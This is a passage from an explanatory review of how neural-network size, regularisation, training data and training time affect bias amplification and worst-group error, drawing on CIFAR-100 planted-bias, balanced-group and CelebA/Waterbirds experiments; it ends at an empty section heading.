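The V comes from one dataset and one family of networks, with a group signal that is unusually easy to see. The proposed cause of the low-capacity side depends on the group being easier to learn than the class, so a fainter signal might weaken or remove that side. The experiments also varied one setting at a time, so they don't show how the settings interact. For example, the best weight decay for a 110-layer network may be wrong for an 8-layer one.

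Studies with other measures have not found a consistent effect of size. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) compared ResNets of 18 to 101 layers on seven datasets. The larger ones tended to be slightly more accurate overall, but not consistently more accurate for the worst-off group. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) examined 11 sets of models that differed only in the size of their image-processing network, and the benefit of size disappeared on UrbanCars, a harder test of bias. In *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, Bell and Sagun (2022) found that, with balanced groups, wider networks amplified accuracy gaps less and weight decay had almost no effect.

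Weight decay is also the least convincing of the three ways to vary capacity. ResNets normally use batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network during training. If every weight in a normalised layer shrinks by the same factor, the layer's output stays the same, so a penalty on large weights barely limits what the network can compute. However, smaller weights make each update change the layer more, which has the same effect as a higher learning rate.

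Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization*, tested this on CIFAR-100 with a 32-layer ResNet. Weight decay raised the network's accuracy from 73.6% to 77.7%. They then trained the network without weight decay in its normalised layers, but after each epoch rescaled the weights to the size they would have had with weight decay. This recovered almost all of the gain. Weight decay in the final layer, the only one without normalisation, made little difference. Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?*, found that weight decay affects training differently in convolutional and fully connected networks.

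The V-shaped result for weight decay may therefore partly reflect a change in the effective learning rate. If so, the two best weight-decay values would depend on Hall and colleagues' learning-rate schedule as well as their data. Depth and width change capacity more directly, so the experiments that vary them are stronger evidence that capacity itself matters.

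## Planted-bias experiments: training-set size and training time

Within the limits of its capacity, what a network learns depends on how many examples it gets and how long it trains on them. Hall and colleagues tested these two factors on their inverted CIFAR-100 images with the same 110-layer ResNet.

### Training-set size

Hall and colleagues trained networks on subsets containing between 10% and 100% of CIFAR-100's 50,000 training images, stratified so that each subset kept the proportions of the full set. They used more epochs for smaller subsets, so a network with a tenth of the images trained for 5,000 epochs instead of 500. With 128 images per update, every network received roughly 195,000 updates.

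Accuracy rose steadily with more training data. Amplification was low on the smallest subsets, peaked at an intermediate size and then fell. Past that peak, more data increased accuracy and reduced amplification, whereas adding layers or channels to an already large network increased both.

Hall and colleagues say amplification falls on larger subsets because more examples let a network model the data more accurately. They attribute the low amplification scores on the smallest subsets to overfitting. A network trained on few images learns accidental patterns and misses real ones, including the planted bias, so it can't amplify that bias.

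The overfitting explanation is a conjecture, and it is a little surprising because inversion is easy to detect. A network trained to detect inversion was right on 96% of CIFAR-100 test images, so a network might learn a good deal about it even from 5,000 images.

Alternatively, the small-data networks may have used inversion but made so many other mistakes that their scores stayed low. A classifier that guesses at random gets half of the matching images and half of the conflicting images wrong, so it scores −ε. At ε = 0.3, a network that misclassifies 15% of matching images and 65% of conflicting ones scores only 0.01. One that misclassifies 8% and 55% makes fewer errors on both kinds of image but has a higher score, about 0.05.

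The published curves partly support this. Between the smallest subsets and the peak in amplification, accuracy and amplification rose together, which is possible only if errors on matching images became rarer. Beyond the peak, accuracy rose and amplification fell, so errors on conflicting images must have become rarer. Separate accuracies for matching and conflicting images would show whether the networks trained on little data relied on inversion, but Hall and colleagues reported those only for their training-time experiments.

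The experiment also doesn't fully separate dataset size from repetition. A network trained on the full set saw each image 500 times, while one trained on the smallest subset saw each image 5,000 times. Keeping the number of epochs fixed would remove this difference, but networks trained on less data would then get fewer updates. Running the experiment both ways would help show which effects come from size.

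The networks may also have differed in learning rate. Hall and colleagues changed no other settings. If they also kept the learning-rate drops at epochs 250 and 375, the networks with the least data spent more than 90% of their training at the lowest rate, compared with 25% for networks trained on the full set.

Overconfidence rose as the subsets shrank, even on the smallest ones, where amplification was falling. The two also moved in opposite directions among the smallest networks in the capacity experiments.

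### More data and the worst-off group

Small datasets show no such advantage in experiments that measure accuracy for the worst-off group. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary classifiers on Coloured MNIST, where a handwritten digit's colour correlates with its class. Worst-group accuracy rose from 60% with 1,000 examples to 76% with 5,000. On Waterbirds, it rose from 62% with 1,000 examples to 74% with 5,000 and 79% with at least 10,000.

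This is consistent with the low amplification on small subsets of CIFAR-100, because mistakes on matching images can't offset mistakes on conflicting ones in worst-group accuracy. In the example with invented error rates, the network with an amplification score of 0.01 has the lower worst-group accuracy. Someone who runs a pilot study on a small sample could therefore find little amplification in a network that performs badly for some groups, then see amplification rise as they collect more data.

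The make-up of the training data can matter as much as the amount. With 2,000 coloured digits, Zhou and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 54% when colour was equally reliable throughout the data and 76% when its reliability differed strongly between parts of the data.

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* reports a similar pattern across 194 publicly available models. Those trained on more data tended to have better worst-group accuracy, with a correlation of 0.41 even on tests that combined several biases. Models trained on curated data did up to 25% better than models trained on the same amount of unfiltered data. Comparing public models gives weaker evidence about training-set size than a controlled experiment, because the models differ in many other ways.

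### Amplification during training

To study training time, Hall and colleagues trained 50 networks on CIFAR-100 with ε = 0.3 and measured amplification throughout the 500 epochs. Amplification was strongest early in training and declined gradually as accuracy improved, but it rose slightly after each drop in the learning rate, most clearly after the last one.

They then measured test accuracy separately for the four combinations of class and group. Accuracy quickly became high on the two matching combinations, but it started very low on the two conflicting ones and rose much more slowly.

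These accuracies suggest that the network first learns to detect inversion, which reduces the loss quickly because inversion alone gives the right answer for 80% of these images. This also pushes amplification towards its ceiling. Inversion doesn't help with the other 20% of images, which then account for most of the loss. To reduce the loss further, the network has to learn something about the objects. As it does, accuracy on conflicting images rises and amplification falls.

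These accuracies are for test images, which matters because a network can also reduce its training loss by memorising the exceptions one by one, and that would not help with new images. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) found signs of this in networks that had finished training. The networks classified the examples that fit a spurious correlation by a shared rule and fitted the exceptions individually. Applying the same small disturbance to every image changed the predictions for the exceptions far more often. Judged by training accuracy alone, a network could therefore seem to have stopped relying on the group when it had only memorised the exceptions.

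In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) observed the same order of learning on Coloured MNIST. Their network learned colour quickly, and the digit became dominant only later. Adding random noise to the images strengthened the network's reliance on colour, although the noise carried no information about the class. Training with smaller batches, which makes the updates more erratic, weakened that reliance.

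One possible reason for the small rises after the learning-rate drops is that a lower learning rate makes updates less erratic, as a larger batch does. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reports results consistent with this. Networks trained at higher rates relied less on spurious features, and on ImageNet they made less use of backgrounds and textures. However, it compared networks trained at different rates, so it doesn't show what happens when the rate drops partway through training.

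If accuracy also improved after each drop, then, as with the large networks in the capacity experiments, the rises do not necessarily mean that predictions for conflicting images got worse.

### Swapping the class and the group

The early amplification might occur because any half-trained network exaggerates correlations, or because the initial learning rate is high. Hall and colleagues tested their own explanation, that it depends on which signal is easier to learn, by swapping the roles of class and group. The network now had to predict whether an image was inverted, and the object in the image determined its group. They kept ε at 0.3 and again trained 50 networks.

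This time the networks dampened the bias early in training, and the dampening largely disappeared later.

The reversal is strong evidence that amplification changes during training because of the order in which the network learns the signals. Both experiments used the same kind of images, the same correlation and the same training schedule. If half-trained networks always exaggerated correlations, or if a high learning rate were enough to cause amplification, both experiments should have shown amplification early in training. Instead, the early effect changed direction when the class became the easier signal to learn. The swap also makes the whole task easier, but that alone would more naturally explain weaker amplification than a reversal.

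Hall and colleagues suggest that the dampening later disappeared because the networks began to use the objects as well, but it would also shrink if the networks made fewer mistakes. A network that ignores the group and has the same error rate, e, on matching and conflicting images scores −2ε · e. At ε = 0.3, its score moves from −0.12 to −0.024 as its error rate falls from 20% to 4%. The early dampening supports the explanation based on the order of learning, but its later disappearance doesn't show that the networks had started to rely on the group.

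### Early stopping

When the group is easier to recognise than the class, stopping early is likely to increase amplification, because the network has learned the group but not yet much about the class. The usual stopping rules do little to prevent this because they are based on average performance on a validation set. At ε = 0.3, four fifths of that set are matching images, on which the network already does well. If progress slows after the network has learned the group, a rule that ends training after only a few epochs without improvement could do so near the point of greatest amplification.

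Training to the last epoch doesn't minimise amplification either, because amplification rises slightly at the end. As with weight decay, a developer would have to measure amplification on validation data with group labels and weigh it against accuracy.

When the class is easier to recognise, a network stopped early is more likely to dampen the bias. This is not necessarily an advantage, because longer training would remove some of the mistakes that cause the dampening.

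In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) measured how much extra training a small group can need. They cut one class of CIFAR-10 to 1% of its normal size and trained an 18-layer ResNet. Accuracy on that class stayed near zero for about 60 epochs and took nearly four times as many epochs as overall accuracy to reach 90%. It took about twice as many when they kept 30% of the class, and there was no delay when they kept 80%.

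The delay was shorter in larger networks, but it didn't disappear. With 1% of the class, a 101-layer ResNet still needed about two and a half times as many epochs for the rare class as for overall accuracy. Bachoc and colleagues also trained a network on EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images in which about 3% were bluish. The network took 45% longer to reach 90% accuracy on those images than overall.

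These results measure training accuracy, so they may partly reflect memorisation. The small group in the CIFAR-10 experiment was also a separate class, and it was hard to learn because it was rare, not because class and group were correlated. The results still show that a model can reach good average accuracy long before it reaches good accuracy on a small part of the data.

Stopping training early would have reduced gender bias in the language model Pythia-6.9b. In *Fairness Dynamics During Training*, Patel, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) gave saved versions of the model sentences about people in different occupations and asked for the gender of one person. After about 80,000 training steps, the model became better and more confident when the right answer was "male" than when it was "female". Stopping at that point would have reduced the gap on their fairness measure from 0.73 to 0.05 and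 lowered accuracy on a general word-prediction test by 1.7%.

The measure compares how close the model comes to the right answer for each gender. It has no baseline from the training data, so it can't show whether the model amplified a bias or only reproduced it. But the result is a good reason not to conclude from the main CIFAR-100 finding that longer training is generally fairer.

### When longer training doesn't correct the bias

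The gradual decline in amplification depends on having enough conflicting images to make the group signal unreliable. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed what can happen without them in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*. They laid a texture over each CIFAR-10 image and first trained networks on data where the texture predicted the class no better than chance. On test images whose texture belonged to another class, the networks chose the object's class 30.5% of the time and the texture's class 6.8%.

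Park and colleagues then continued training the networks on images where texture was a highly reliable guide to the object. On images where the two conflicted, the networks followed the texture 82.7% of the time after one epoch and every time after 48. Longer training therefore increased their reliance on texture, and the benefit of their better start did not last.

*Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* (2026) describes an experiment that varied how strongly a planted shortcut correlated with the class label in CIFAR-10. After training, accuracy on images without the shortcut was 78.2% when the correlation was 0.5 and 58.5% when it was 0.95. With a perfect correlation, accuracy was 10.2%, about chance level for ten classes.

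Weight decay also affected whether the networks moved away from the shortcut. At a correlation of 0.95, networks with weak weight decay relied on the shortcut for all 200 epochs. Those with intermediate values began to use the real features later in training. Those with the strongest values learned poorly from the start. A result about training time may therefore hold only for a particular level of regularisation.

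The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns the loss into weight updates, can matter too. Hall and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent (SGD). In an experiment with artificial features, *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) found that networks trained with SGD learned a spurious feature early and kept it while gradually learning some of the real one. Networks trained with Adam, another common optimiser, also learned the spurious feature early but soon lost it.

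### A single pass over a very large dataset

Hall and colleagues studied training time partly because developers may not be able to train to convergence on very large datasets. Their experiment gives only limited guidance there, because they trained their networks for 500 passes over the same 50,000 images.

One pass over CIFAR-100 takes 391 updates, well within the early part of the 500-epoch training. One pass over 25 million images would take as many updates as all 500 epochs, without repeating an image. A model trained this way could go through most of the decline in amplification if the decline depends on the number of updates, but might not if it depends on seeing the same conflicting images repeatedly. Updates and repetitions increased together in the experiment, so it can't distinguish between these possibilities.

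Simulations in LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, suggest that repeating training examples isn't always necessary. LaBonte and Muthukumar trained a small two-layer network on artificial data, drawing 5,000 new examples for every update. A single input identified the group, while the class depended on a combination of two others, which made the class harder to learn.

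The network learned the group first. When 10% of the examples were conflicting (ε = 0.4), the group signal continued to suppress learning of the class. When conflicting examples were common enough, parts of the network began to learn the class after about 500 updates, or 2.5 million examples. The network eventually classified both matching and conflicting examples correctly, but it retained the group signal.

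The simulated task is much simpler than recognising photographs, and the simulations don't measure directional amplification. But they suggest that the strength of the correlation would still matter in a single pass through the data. A large dataset contains many correlations of different strengths, so a model could overcome only some of them in one pass.

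## Experiments with balanced groups of unequal difficulty

In the planted-bias experiments, a network could use the group to guess the class. Bell and Sagun removed that possibility by using groups of equal size, each with as many positive as negative examples. But one group was harder to classify than the other. Networks trained on both groups together could end up with a larger accuracy gap between them than expected from this difference in difficulty.

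Bell and Sagun attribute their results to simplicity bias, the tendency of networks trained with stochastic gradient descent to learn simple patterns over complex ones. Other researchers had used it to explain why networks learn majority classes first or rely on spurious correlations. Bell and Sagun argue that a network may favour any class or group that is simple for the network to learn, at the expense of those that are complex.

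### Measuring the amplification of a gap

A gap in accuracy isn't amplification if one group is simply harder. To separate the two, Bell and Sagun compare two ways of training the same kind of network:

- The estimated disparity is the accuracy gap when each group has its own network.
- The observed disparity is the accuracy gap when one network learns both groups.

The difficulty amplification factor, k, is the observed disparity divided by the estimated one. Suppose separate networks reach 94% accuracy on the easy group and 86% on the hard group, and a joint network reaches 92% and 82%. The gap grows from 8 to 10 points, so k = 10/8 = 1.25. A value of 1 means joint training leaves the gap unchanged, and a value below 1 means the gap shrinks.

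The same k can describe very different outcomes, as these invented numbers show.

| Case | Separate networks, easy / hard | Joint network, easy / hard | Gap, separate → joint | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups lose accuracy | 94% / 86% | 92% / 82% | 8 → 10 points | 1.25 |
| Both groups gain accuracy | 94% / 86% | 97% / 87% | 8 → 10 points | 1.25 |
| The gap shrinks because accuracy falls | 94% / 86% | 84% / 80% | 8 → 4 points | 0.5 |

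Most people in the hard group would prefer the second case to the third, even though k is much higher in the second. Reports of k should therefore include the accuracies.

Amplification in balanced data is consistent with the planted-bias experiments, in which Hall and colleagues found no amplification at ε = 0, because the two studies measured different things. Suppose the hard group in the first row of the table has 100 positive and 100 negative test images, and the joint network gets 18 of each wrong. It still predicts "positive" for 100 of the 200 images, the same number as in the labels. The directional measure is zero, as it always is on balanced labels, while the accuracy gap has grown by a quarter.

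The data also differed. Hall and colleagues created their groups by inverting images at random within each class, so there is little reason to expect one group to be much harder than the other. If the estimated disparity were near zero, there would be almost nothing to amplify, and k would be too unstable to interpret.

### The CIFAR-100 experiment

Classes can differ greatly in difficulty even with equal numbers of training images. In *Reducing Class Bias In Data-Balanced Datasets Through Hardness-Based Resampling*, Pukowski and Osmani (2025) trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-100, which has 500 training images for each of its 100 classes. The networks recognised 95% of the motorcycles but only 51% of the boys.

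Bell and Sagun used such differences in difficulty to define groups. They combined an easy pair of CIFAR-100 classes with a hard pair into one binary task, labelling one class from each pair positive and the other negative. For example, if the easy pair were motorcycles and apples and the hard pair boys and girls, the network might have to label motorcycles and boys "positive" and apples and girls "negative". Each image's group is the pair it comes from. They sampled 30 such tasks and repeated the experiment on Fashion MNIST and on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten letters and digits.

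For ResNet-18, k was 1.19 ± 0.12, so the joint network's gap was typically about a fifth larger than the estimated one. For LeNet, a much smaller convolutional design from the 1990s, k was 0.84 ± 0.04. The evidence that LeNet shrinks gaps is firmer than the evidence that ResNet-18 widens them, because the LeNet estimate is four times its margin below 1, while the ResNet-18 estimate is about one and a half times its margin above 1.

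A weak model may show little amplification because it does poorly on every group, so LeNet's lower value doesn't make it the fairer choice. In a binary task, guessing is right half the time, so a network that reaches only 60% accuracy on the easy group has little room for a gap in either direction. Bell and Sagun point out that the models with the best average accuracy, which people usually choose, are among those that amplify bias.

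### Width, training time and regularisation

As networks became wider, k fell towards 1, perhaps because the easy and hard pairs compete less when the network has room for more features. But a k of 1 still leaves the original gap in place, and there is no reason to expect even wider networks to close it.

This differs from the V-shaped capacity result in the planted-bias experiments, where amplification rose again in large networks. Those networks could use the group as evidence about the class, which isn't possible here. Network size may therefore have a different effect when the group is informative than when it is merely harder to classify. LeNet is a possible exception, since it is small and has a k below 1, but it differs from a ResNet in much more than width.

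During training, k peaked early near 1.2 and then settled just above 1. Simplicity bias would produce this pattern, because the network would improve quickly on the easy pair and catch up on the hard pair later. Early stopping therefore carries the same risk here as in Hall and colleagues' main experiment.

Weight decay hardly changed k. This seems to conflict with the findings of Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), who reported in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* that weight decay and data augmentation (altering training images, for example by cropping them) can produce models that are unfair across classes. In one of their examples, adding random crops when training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet cut its later accuracy on one class of a wildlife dataset from 70% to 30%. They also note that weight decay can lower accuracy on some classes, even though it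 involves no assumption about what the images show.

Both findings can be true because k is a ratio. If stronger weight decay widened the gap between separate networks from 8 to 12 points and the gap in the joint network from 10 to 15, k would stay at 1.25 even though the hard group fell further behind. A flat k shows only that weight decay changes both gaps by about the same proportion, so weight decay may still harm the hard group.

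A gradient penalty, by contrast, brought k below 1. A gradient describes how fast one quantity changes as others change, and a penalty of this type adds its squared size to the loss:

penalised loss = ordinary loss + μ · ‖gradient‖²

The number μ sets the strength of the penalty. Some gradient penalties use the gradient with respect to the pixels, which discourages sharp changes in the network's output when the image changes slightly. Others use the gradient with respect to the weights, which favours solutions where a small change in the weights makes little difference. Both limit sensitivity to small changes, whereas weight decay limits the size of the weights.

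The penalty may have this effect because a network often fits an easy distinction by responding very strongly to a few features, which the penalty discourages. The lower k alone is not enough to confirm this explanation. A penalty could also shrink the gap by reducing accuracy on the easy group, as in the last row of the table above, so a developer would need to check the accuracy of both groups before adopting it.

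### Does the comparison isolate joint training?

Training each group alone means the groups no longer share a network, but it also halves the total amount of training data. In the CIFAR-100 design, a pair of classes has 1,000 training images, while the joint task has 2,000. If all networks train for the same number of epochs with the same batch size, the joint network also gets twice as many weight updates.

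The number of images from each group is the same in both conditions, though. A network trained only on boys and girls gets 1,000 images of them, as does the joint network. The joint network also gets 1,000 images from the other group, and their effect is much of what k is meant to measure. So the halving is less of a problem than it sounds, at least if both networks have trained long enough.

One check is to halve the joint training set so that the totals match. This leaves each group with only 500 images in the joint network, which may hurt a hard group more than an easy one. Doubling the data for each separate network also matches the totals, but it gives each group more images in separate training than in joint training. No version keeps both the total and the number per group equal. If k stayed above 1 under several of these comparisons, the amount of data would be an unlikely explanation.

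The other complication is that the published k is the slope of a regression across tasks, not an average of 30 ratios. A regression is a good choice because it gives less influence to tasks where the separate networks differ little and the ratio is therefore noisy. CIFAR-100 has 100 test images per class, so a pair has 200, and at 80% accuracy the standard error from sampling those images is about 2.8 points. If the separate networks differ by only 1 point, a joint gap of 3 points would give k = 3, most of which could be chance.

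But the slope doesn't always show a constant increase. If joint training added 2 points to the gap in every task, a regression line with a free intercept would have a slope of 1, while a line forced through the origin would have a slope above 1. Bell and Sagun also fitted a regression with nuisance terms, which allow for other influences on the observed gap.

Random variation in the estimated disparities can also lower the estimated slope. If the true gaps have a standard deviation of 10 points across tasks and retraining adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 4 points, an ordinary regression would estimate a true slope of 1 as 100/(100 + 16) = 0.86. This noise can't explain a slope above 1, so correcting for it would, if anything, strengthen the ResNet-18 result. It could partly explain why LeNet's slope is below 1.

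Even a precise slope describes the set of tasks as a whole, so joint training could still have narrowed the gap in some tasks with a k of 1.19.

### When joint training shrinks the gap

Subramonian and colleagues later reproduced amplification with balanced groups in a mathematical theory and in simulations, but they found the opposite in an experiment with a convolutional network. They trained the network to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9 in Coloured MNIST. Each digit was red or green at random, independently of its label, so colour defined two balanced groups. To make the green digits harder to classify, they flipped 25% of the training labels for green digits and only 5% for red ones.

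The separate networks developed a large gap because the one trained on green digits had to learn from poor labels. Averaged over ten random starts, the joint network's gap stayed comparatively small throughout training, so k was below 1. Red and green digits follow the same rule, so the joint network could learn it from the cleaner red labels and apply it to both.

The direction of the result therefore depends on why a group is hard. In Bell and Sagun's CIFAR-100 tasks, learning to tell motorcycles from apples does little to help a classifier tell boys from girls, and the two problems may compete. On Coloured MNIST, every correctly labelled red digit also helps the classifier with the green ones. A group of people whose data are noisy but follow the same pattern as everyone else's might gain from joint training, while a group that needs a different rule might lose.

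### Faces and household objects

Bell and Sagun also tested groups that occur in real photographs. They used FairFace, a collection of face images designed to be balanced by race, and Dollar Street, which contains photographs of everyday objects in homes with different incomes around the world. On both datasets, joint training on balanced data widened the gap between groups beyond the estimated disparity in some comparisons. In others the gap shrank, so training on balanced data about people does not always amplify bias.

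These cases are closer to practice than arbitrary pairs of CIFAR-100 classes, because the same task applies to every group. They are also harder to interpret. For Dollar Street, the classifier used features from a ResNet, which the paper describes as having 18 layers in one place and 50 in another. If a network has learned its features mainly from objects found in richer homes, balancing the final classifier's training data won't make those features represent objects from poorer homes equally well.

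The experiments also tested two possible remedies for the worst-served group. One gave it about 1.6 times as many examples, and the other oversampled it, using its existing examples more often during training. Both increase the group's influence on the loss, but only new examples add information about it.

Pukowski and Osmani's experiments suggest that this distinction matters, although they studied gaps between classes rather than groups. They cut CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 down to balanced subsets, then removed the easiest images from easy classes and added unused images to hard ones. The gap in recall (the share of a class's images that the network recognises) fell by about 1 percentage point on CIFAR-10 and 4 on CIFAR-100. Repeating existing images instead had a smaller or statistically insignificant effect, and sometimes widened the gap.

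They also tried artificial images from a diffusion model. Choosing the hardest of these for the hard classes cut the recall gap on the full CIFAR-100 from 16.5 to 13.8 points. Average performance held steady or rose slightly in most settings. But the networks also assigned the hard classes more often, including wrongly, and the gap between classes grew in precision, the share of images given a label that really belong to that class.

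### How unequal should the data be?

In *Fairness of Deep Ensembles*, Claucich, Hooker and colleagues (2025) tested whether deliberately unbalanced training data could make accuracy more equal than balanced data does, keeping the total amount of data fixed. With artificial data, a 50–50 split was best when both groups were equally hard. As they flipped more of one group's training labels, the best split gave that group a larger share of the data, up to 80%. The split with the smallest accuracy gap also had the highest overall accuracy.

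They then trained ResNet-50s to recognise blond hair in CelebA, with equal numbers of blond and non-blond people of each gender. The models were less accurate for men when the groups were balanced. Training on 80% men narrowed the gap by 3.4 points and raised overall accuracy by 0.45%. For lung opacity in chest X-rays, the gap with balanced groups was small, and the best split was 60% women.

Claucich and colleagues call a group harder if the model performs worse on it after balanced joint training. This performance gap corresponds to Bell and Sagun's observed disparity, which already includes any amplification, so we can't tell from the results how much of the improvement came from reducing k. Part of the gap also came from the randomness of single training runs. When Claucich and colleagues combined 20 CelebA models that differed only in the randomness of their initialisation and training,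 accuracy rose by 1.5 points for men and 0.7 for women.

Giving a poorly classified group a larger share of the training data doesn't always improve accuracy for that group. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025), Alloula, Jones and colleagues fine-tuned existing models on datasets of fixed size, varying a group's share from 0 to 100% in steps of ten points. On one set of chest X-rays, accuracy for older patients was the same whether the fine-tuning data contained only older patients or none. On a set of skin images from several sources, accuracy for one source was almost 10% lower when the model had been trained on no images from it. Neither a group's rarity in the earlier training data nor low initial accuracy for that group reliably predicted whether a larger share would help.

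The distance between the groups in the model's latent space, its internal representation of the images, was a better guide to the effect of changing the mixture. If the model represents two groups almost identically within each class, it learns much the same thing from examples of either group, so changing the mixture has little effect. Alloula and colleagues proved a version of this for fine-tuning that changes only the last layer. A developer with a fixed budget could measure this separation first to help decide whether to look for more examples of the worst-served group or for better examples in general.

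## Experiments on network size and errors in minority groups

Real datasets are rarely balanced, and some combinations of class and group may have very few examples. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) call these combinations minority groups. They studied how a model's size affects its errors on them in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*. The claim that overparameterised models rely more on spurious correlations comes from this paper.

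### What worst-group error measures

Sagawa and colleagues measured worst-group error, the highest error rate among the combinations of class and group. It can be high even when bias amplification is close to zero. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) counted only 1,387 blond men in the CelebA training set, about 2% of the men. Suppose a network misses half of the blond men in a similar test set and makes no other mistakes. Its worst-group error is 50%, but it labels 1% of men blond instead of 2%, so its directional amplification is only 0.005. If it also labelled 1% of the other men blond, amplification would fall to about zero and worst-group error would still be 50%.

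Worst-group error measures how often a classifier misclassifies examples that break the correlation, not how often it predicts each label. Higher worst-group error in larger networks is therefore not evidence that they amplify bias more in the directional sense.

### Hair colour and birds

On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues trained 10-layer ResNets to tell blond from non-blond hair, with gender as the group, and varied the networks' width from 1 to 96. On Waterbirds, the task was to tell waterbirds from landbirds, with the background as the group. They passed each image through a fixed, pretrained ResNet-18, combined its outputs into random features, and trained a linear classifier on those features. They varied the model's size by using between 1 and 10,000 features.

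They upweighted the minority groups by dividing each example's loss by its group's share of the training data. On CelebA, one blond man therefore counts about 52 times as much as one non-blond woman, and all four groups of hair colour and gender have equal total weight in the loss.

On both datasets, average test error fell as models got larger, but worst-group error was lowest in small models that couldn't fit all their training data. These were the network of width 1 on CelebA and the model with 90 random features on Waterbirds.

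| Training | Models | Worst-group test error, CelebA | Worst-group test error, Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| With upweighting | Best small model | 25.6% | 26.6% |
| With upweighting | Large models with no training error | Rising to over 60% | 42.4% at best |
| Without upweighting | All sizes | Over 50% | About 44% |

Without upweighting (bottom row), worst-group error was high at every model size, so small size alone gave no advantage. Upweighting helped the small models, but the large ones got little or none of that benefit. The experiments therefore show that increasing model size can undo the benefit of upweighting, but not that large networks are more biased in general.

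### When size stops hurting

Photographs of blond men may differ from others in more than hair colour and gender. To rule out such differences, Sagawa and colleagues generated 3,000 artificial examples. Each had 100 noisy numbers that indicated the class (the core feature) and 100 that indicated the group (the spurious feature). The group matched the class in 90% of examples, which corresponds to ε = 0.4 in the planted-bias experiments.

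They again used random features and upweighting, and found the same pattern. The best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while the worst-group error of very large models levelled off at about 55%. When they replaced the spurious feature with uninformative noise, a large model had the lowest worst-group error, which confirms that the spurious feature caused the large models' higher error.

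They then varied two properties of the data:

- The majority fraction is the share of examples in which group and class match. When it was 50%, large models had a lower worst-group error than any small model. Raising it made size more harmful.
- The spurious-to-core information ratio is the variance of the noise in the core feature divided by the variance of the noise in the spurious feature. A high ratio means that the group is easier to read from the input than the class. Small models did better than large ones only when the ratio was at least 1.

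Increasing network size raised error in minority groups only when both values were high enough. The result for balanced data agrees with Bell and Sagun's finding that increasing network width enlarged accuracy gaps less when groups were balanced. The effect of the information ratio resembles that of the group's visibility in Hall and colleagues' blending experiment, although the measures differ.

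### The memorisation argument

A model large enough to fit every training example can do so by relying on the spurious feature and memorising the exceptions, or by relying on the core feature and memorising the examples where that feature is too noisy to give the right answer. Sagawa and colleagues proposed that training favours whichever solution requires less memorisation.

A rough count for the artificial data shows how this could work. The spurious feature is almost noiseless, so a model that follows it has to memorise only the 300 examples in the minority groups. A model that follows the core feature has to memorise more, about 480 of the 3,000 examples, because averaging the 100 core numbers gives the wrong class about 16% of the time. If the groups were balanced, following the spurious feature would mean memorising 1,500 examples, and the core feature would require less memorisation.

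This count is a simplification, because a model can combine the two features. Sagawa and colleagues made the argument precise for a linear classifier with one core feature, one spurious feature and a large number of noise features. With enough noise features, every example has a nearly unique noise pattern. The classifier can memorise an example by putting weight on its pattern, which barely affects any other prediction, but each memorised example increases the squared size of the weights, ‖w‖². For the two kinds of solution, they proved that

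- some classifier that ignores the core feature has ‖w‖² ≤ A + B · (number of minority examples) / σ²
- every classifier that ignores the spurious feature has ‖w‖² ≥ C · (number of all examples) / σ²

where A, B and C are constants and σ² is the strength of the noise features. Among classifiers that fit all the data with a required margin, training without regularisation leads to the one with the smallest weights. If exceptions are rare enough, that classifier relies on the spurious feature.

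The same analysis explains why upweighting fails. Once a linear classifier can fit every example, training converges to the same solution whatever weight each example has in the loss. Upweighting makes a difference only when the model cannot fit every example, because the weights then affect which ones it gets wrong.

In the theorem's extreme case, with at least 2,000 majority examples for every minority example, a sufficiently large model has a worst-group error of at least two thirds. A model without the noise features can have a worst-group error below one quarter. The effect appeared in the artificial data at a ratio of only 9 to 1, so the theorem shows that the mechanism is possible but doesn't predict when it will start in practice.

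Sagawa and colleagues assumed in their analysis that the core feature is noisier than the spurious one, but suggested that a core feature that is reliable but harder to learn might have the same effect. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues tested a version of this in *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024). Their core feature always indicated the class. The spurious feature was right 90% of the time, but it was larger in the input and so quicker to learn. When the inputs contained no noise specific to each example, the model relied on the spurious feature at first and later switched to the core one. When they did contain such noise, the model memorised the exceptions and never switched. Longer training may therefore correct a model's reliance on the spurious feature only if the model can't reach a low loss by memorising the exceptions.

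You, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, looked for memorisation inside an image network by switching off up to three channels of a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds. Training accuracy changed by up to 12 percentage points for minority groups but by at most about 2 for majority groups. This suggests that the network's correct answers for minority groups depended on very few channels. But the network classified only 48% and 70% of the training images in the two minority groups correctly, so it had not memorised them all.

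*FairDropout* (2025) reports that switching off the neurons that mattered most to individual minority examples improved worst-group test accuracy in about 75% of cases. This supports the argument more strongly, because it suggests that memorisation was harming predictions for new images. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports that networks often classified every minority training example correctly, yet worst-group test accuracy was below 10% in several cases, as we would expect if the argument were right. None of these results shows that memorisation increases with network size.

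### Regularisation

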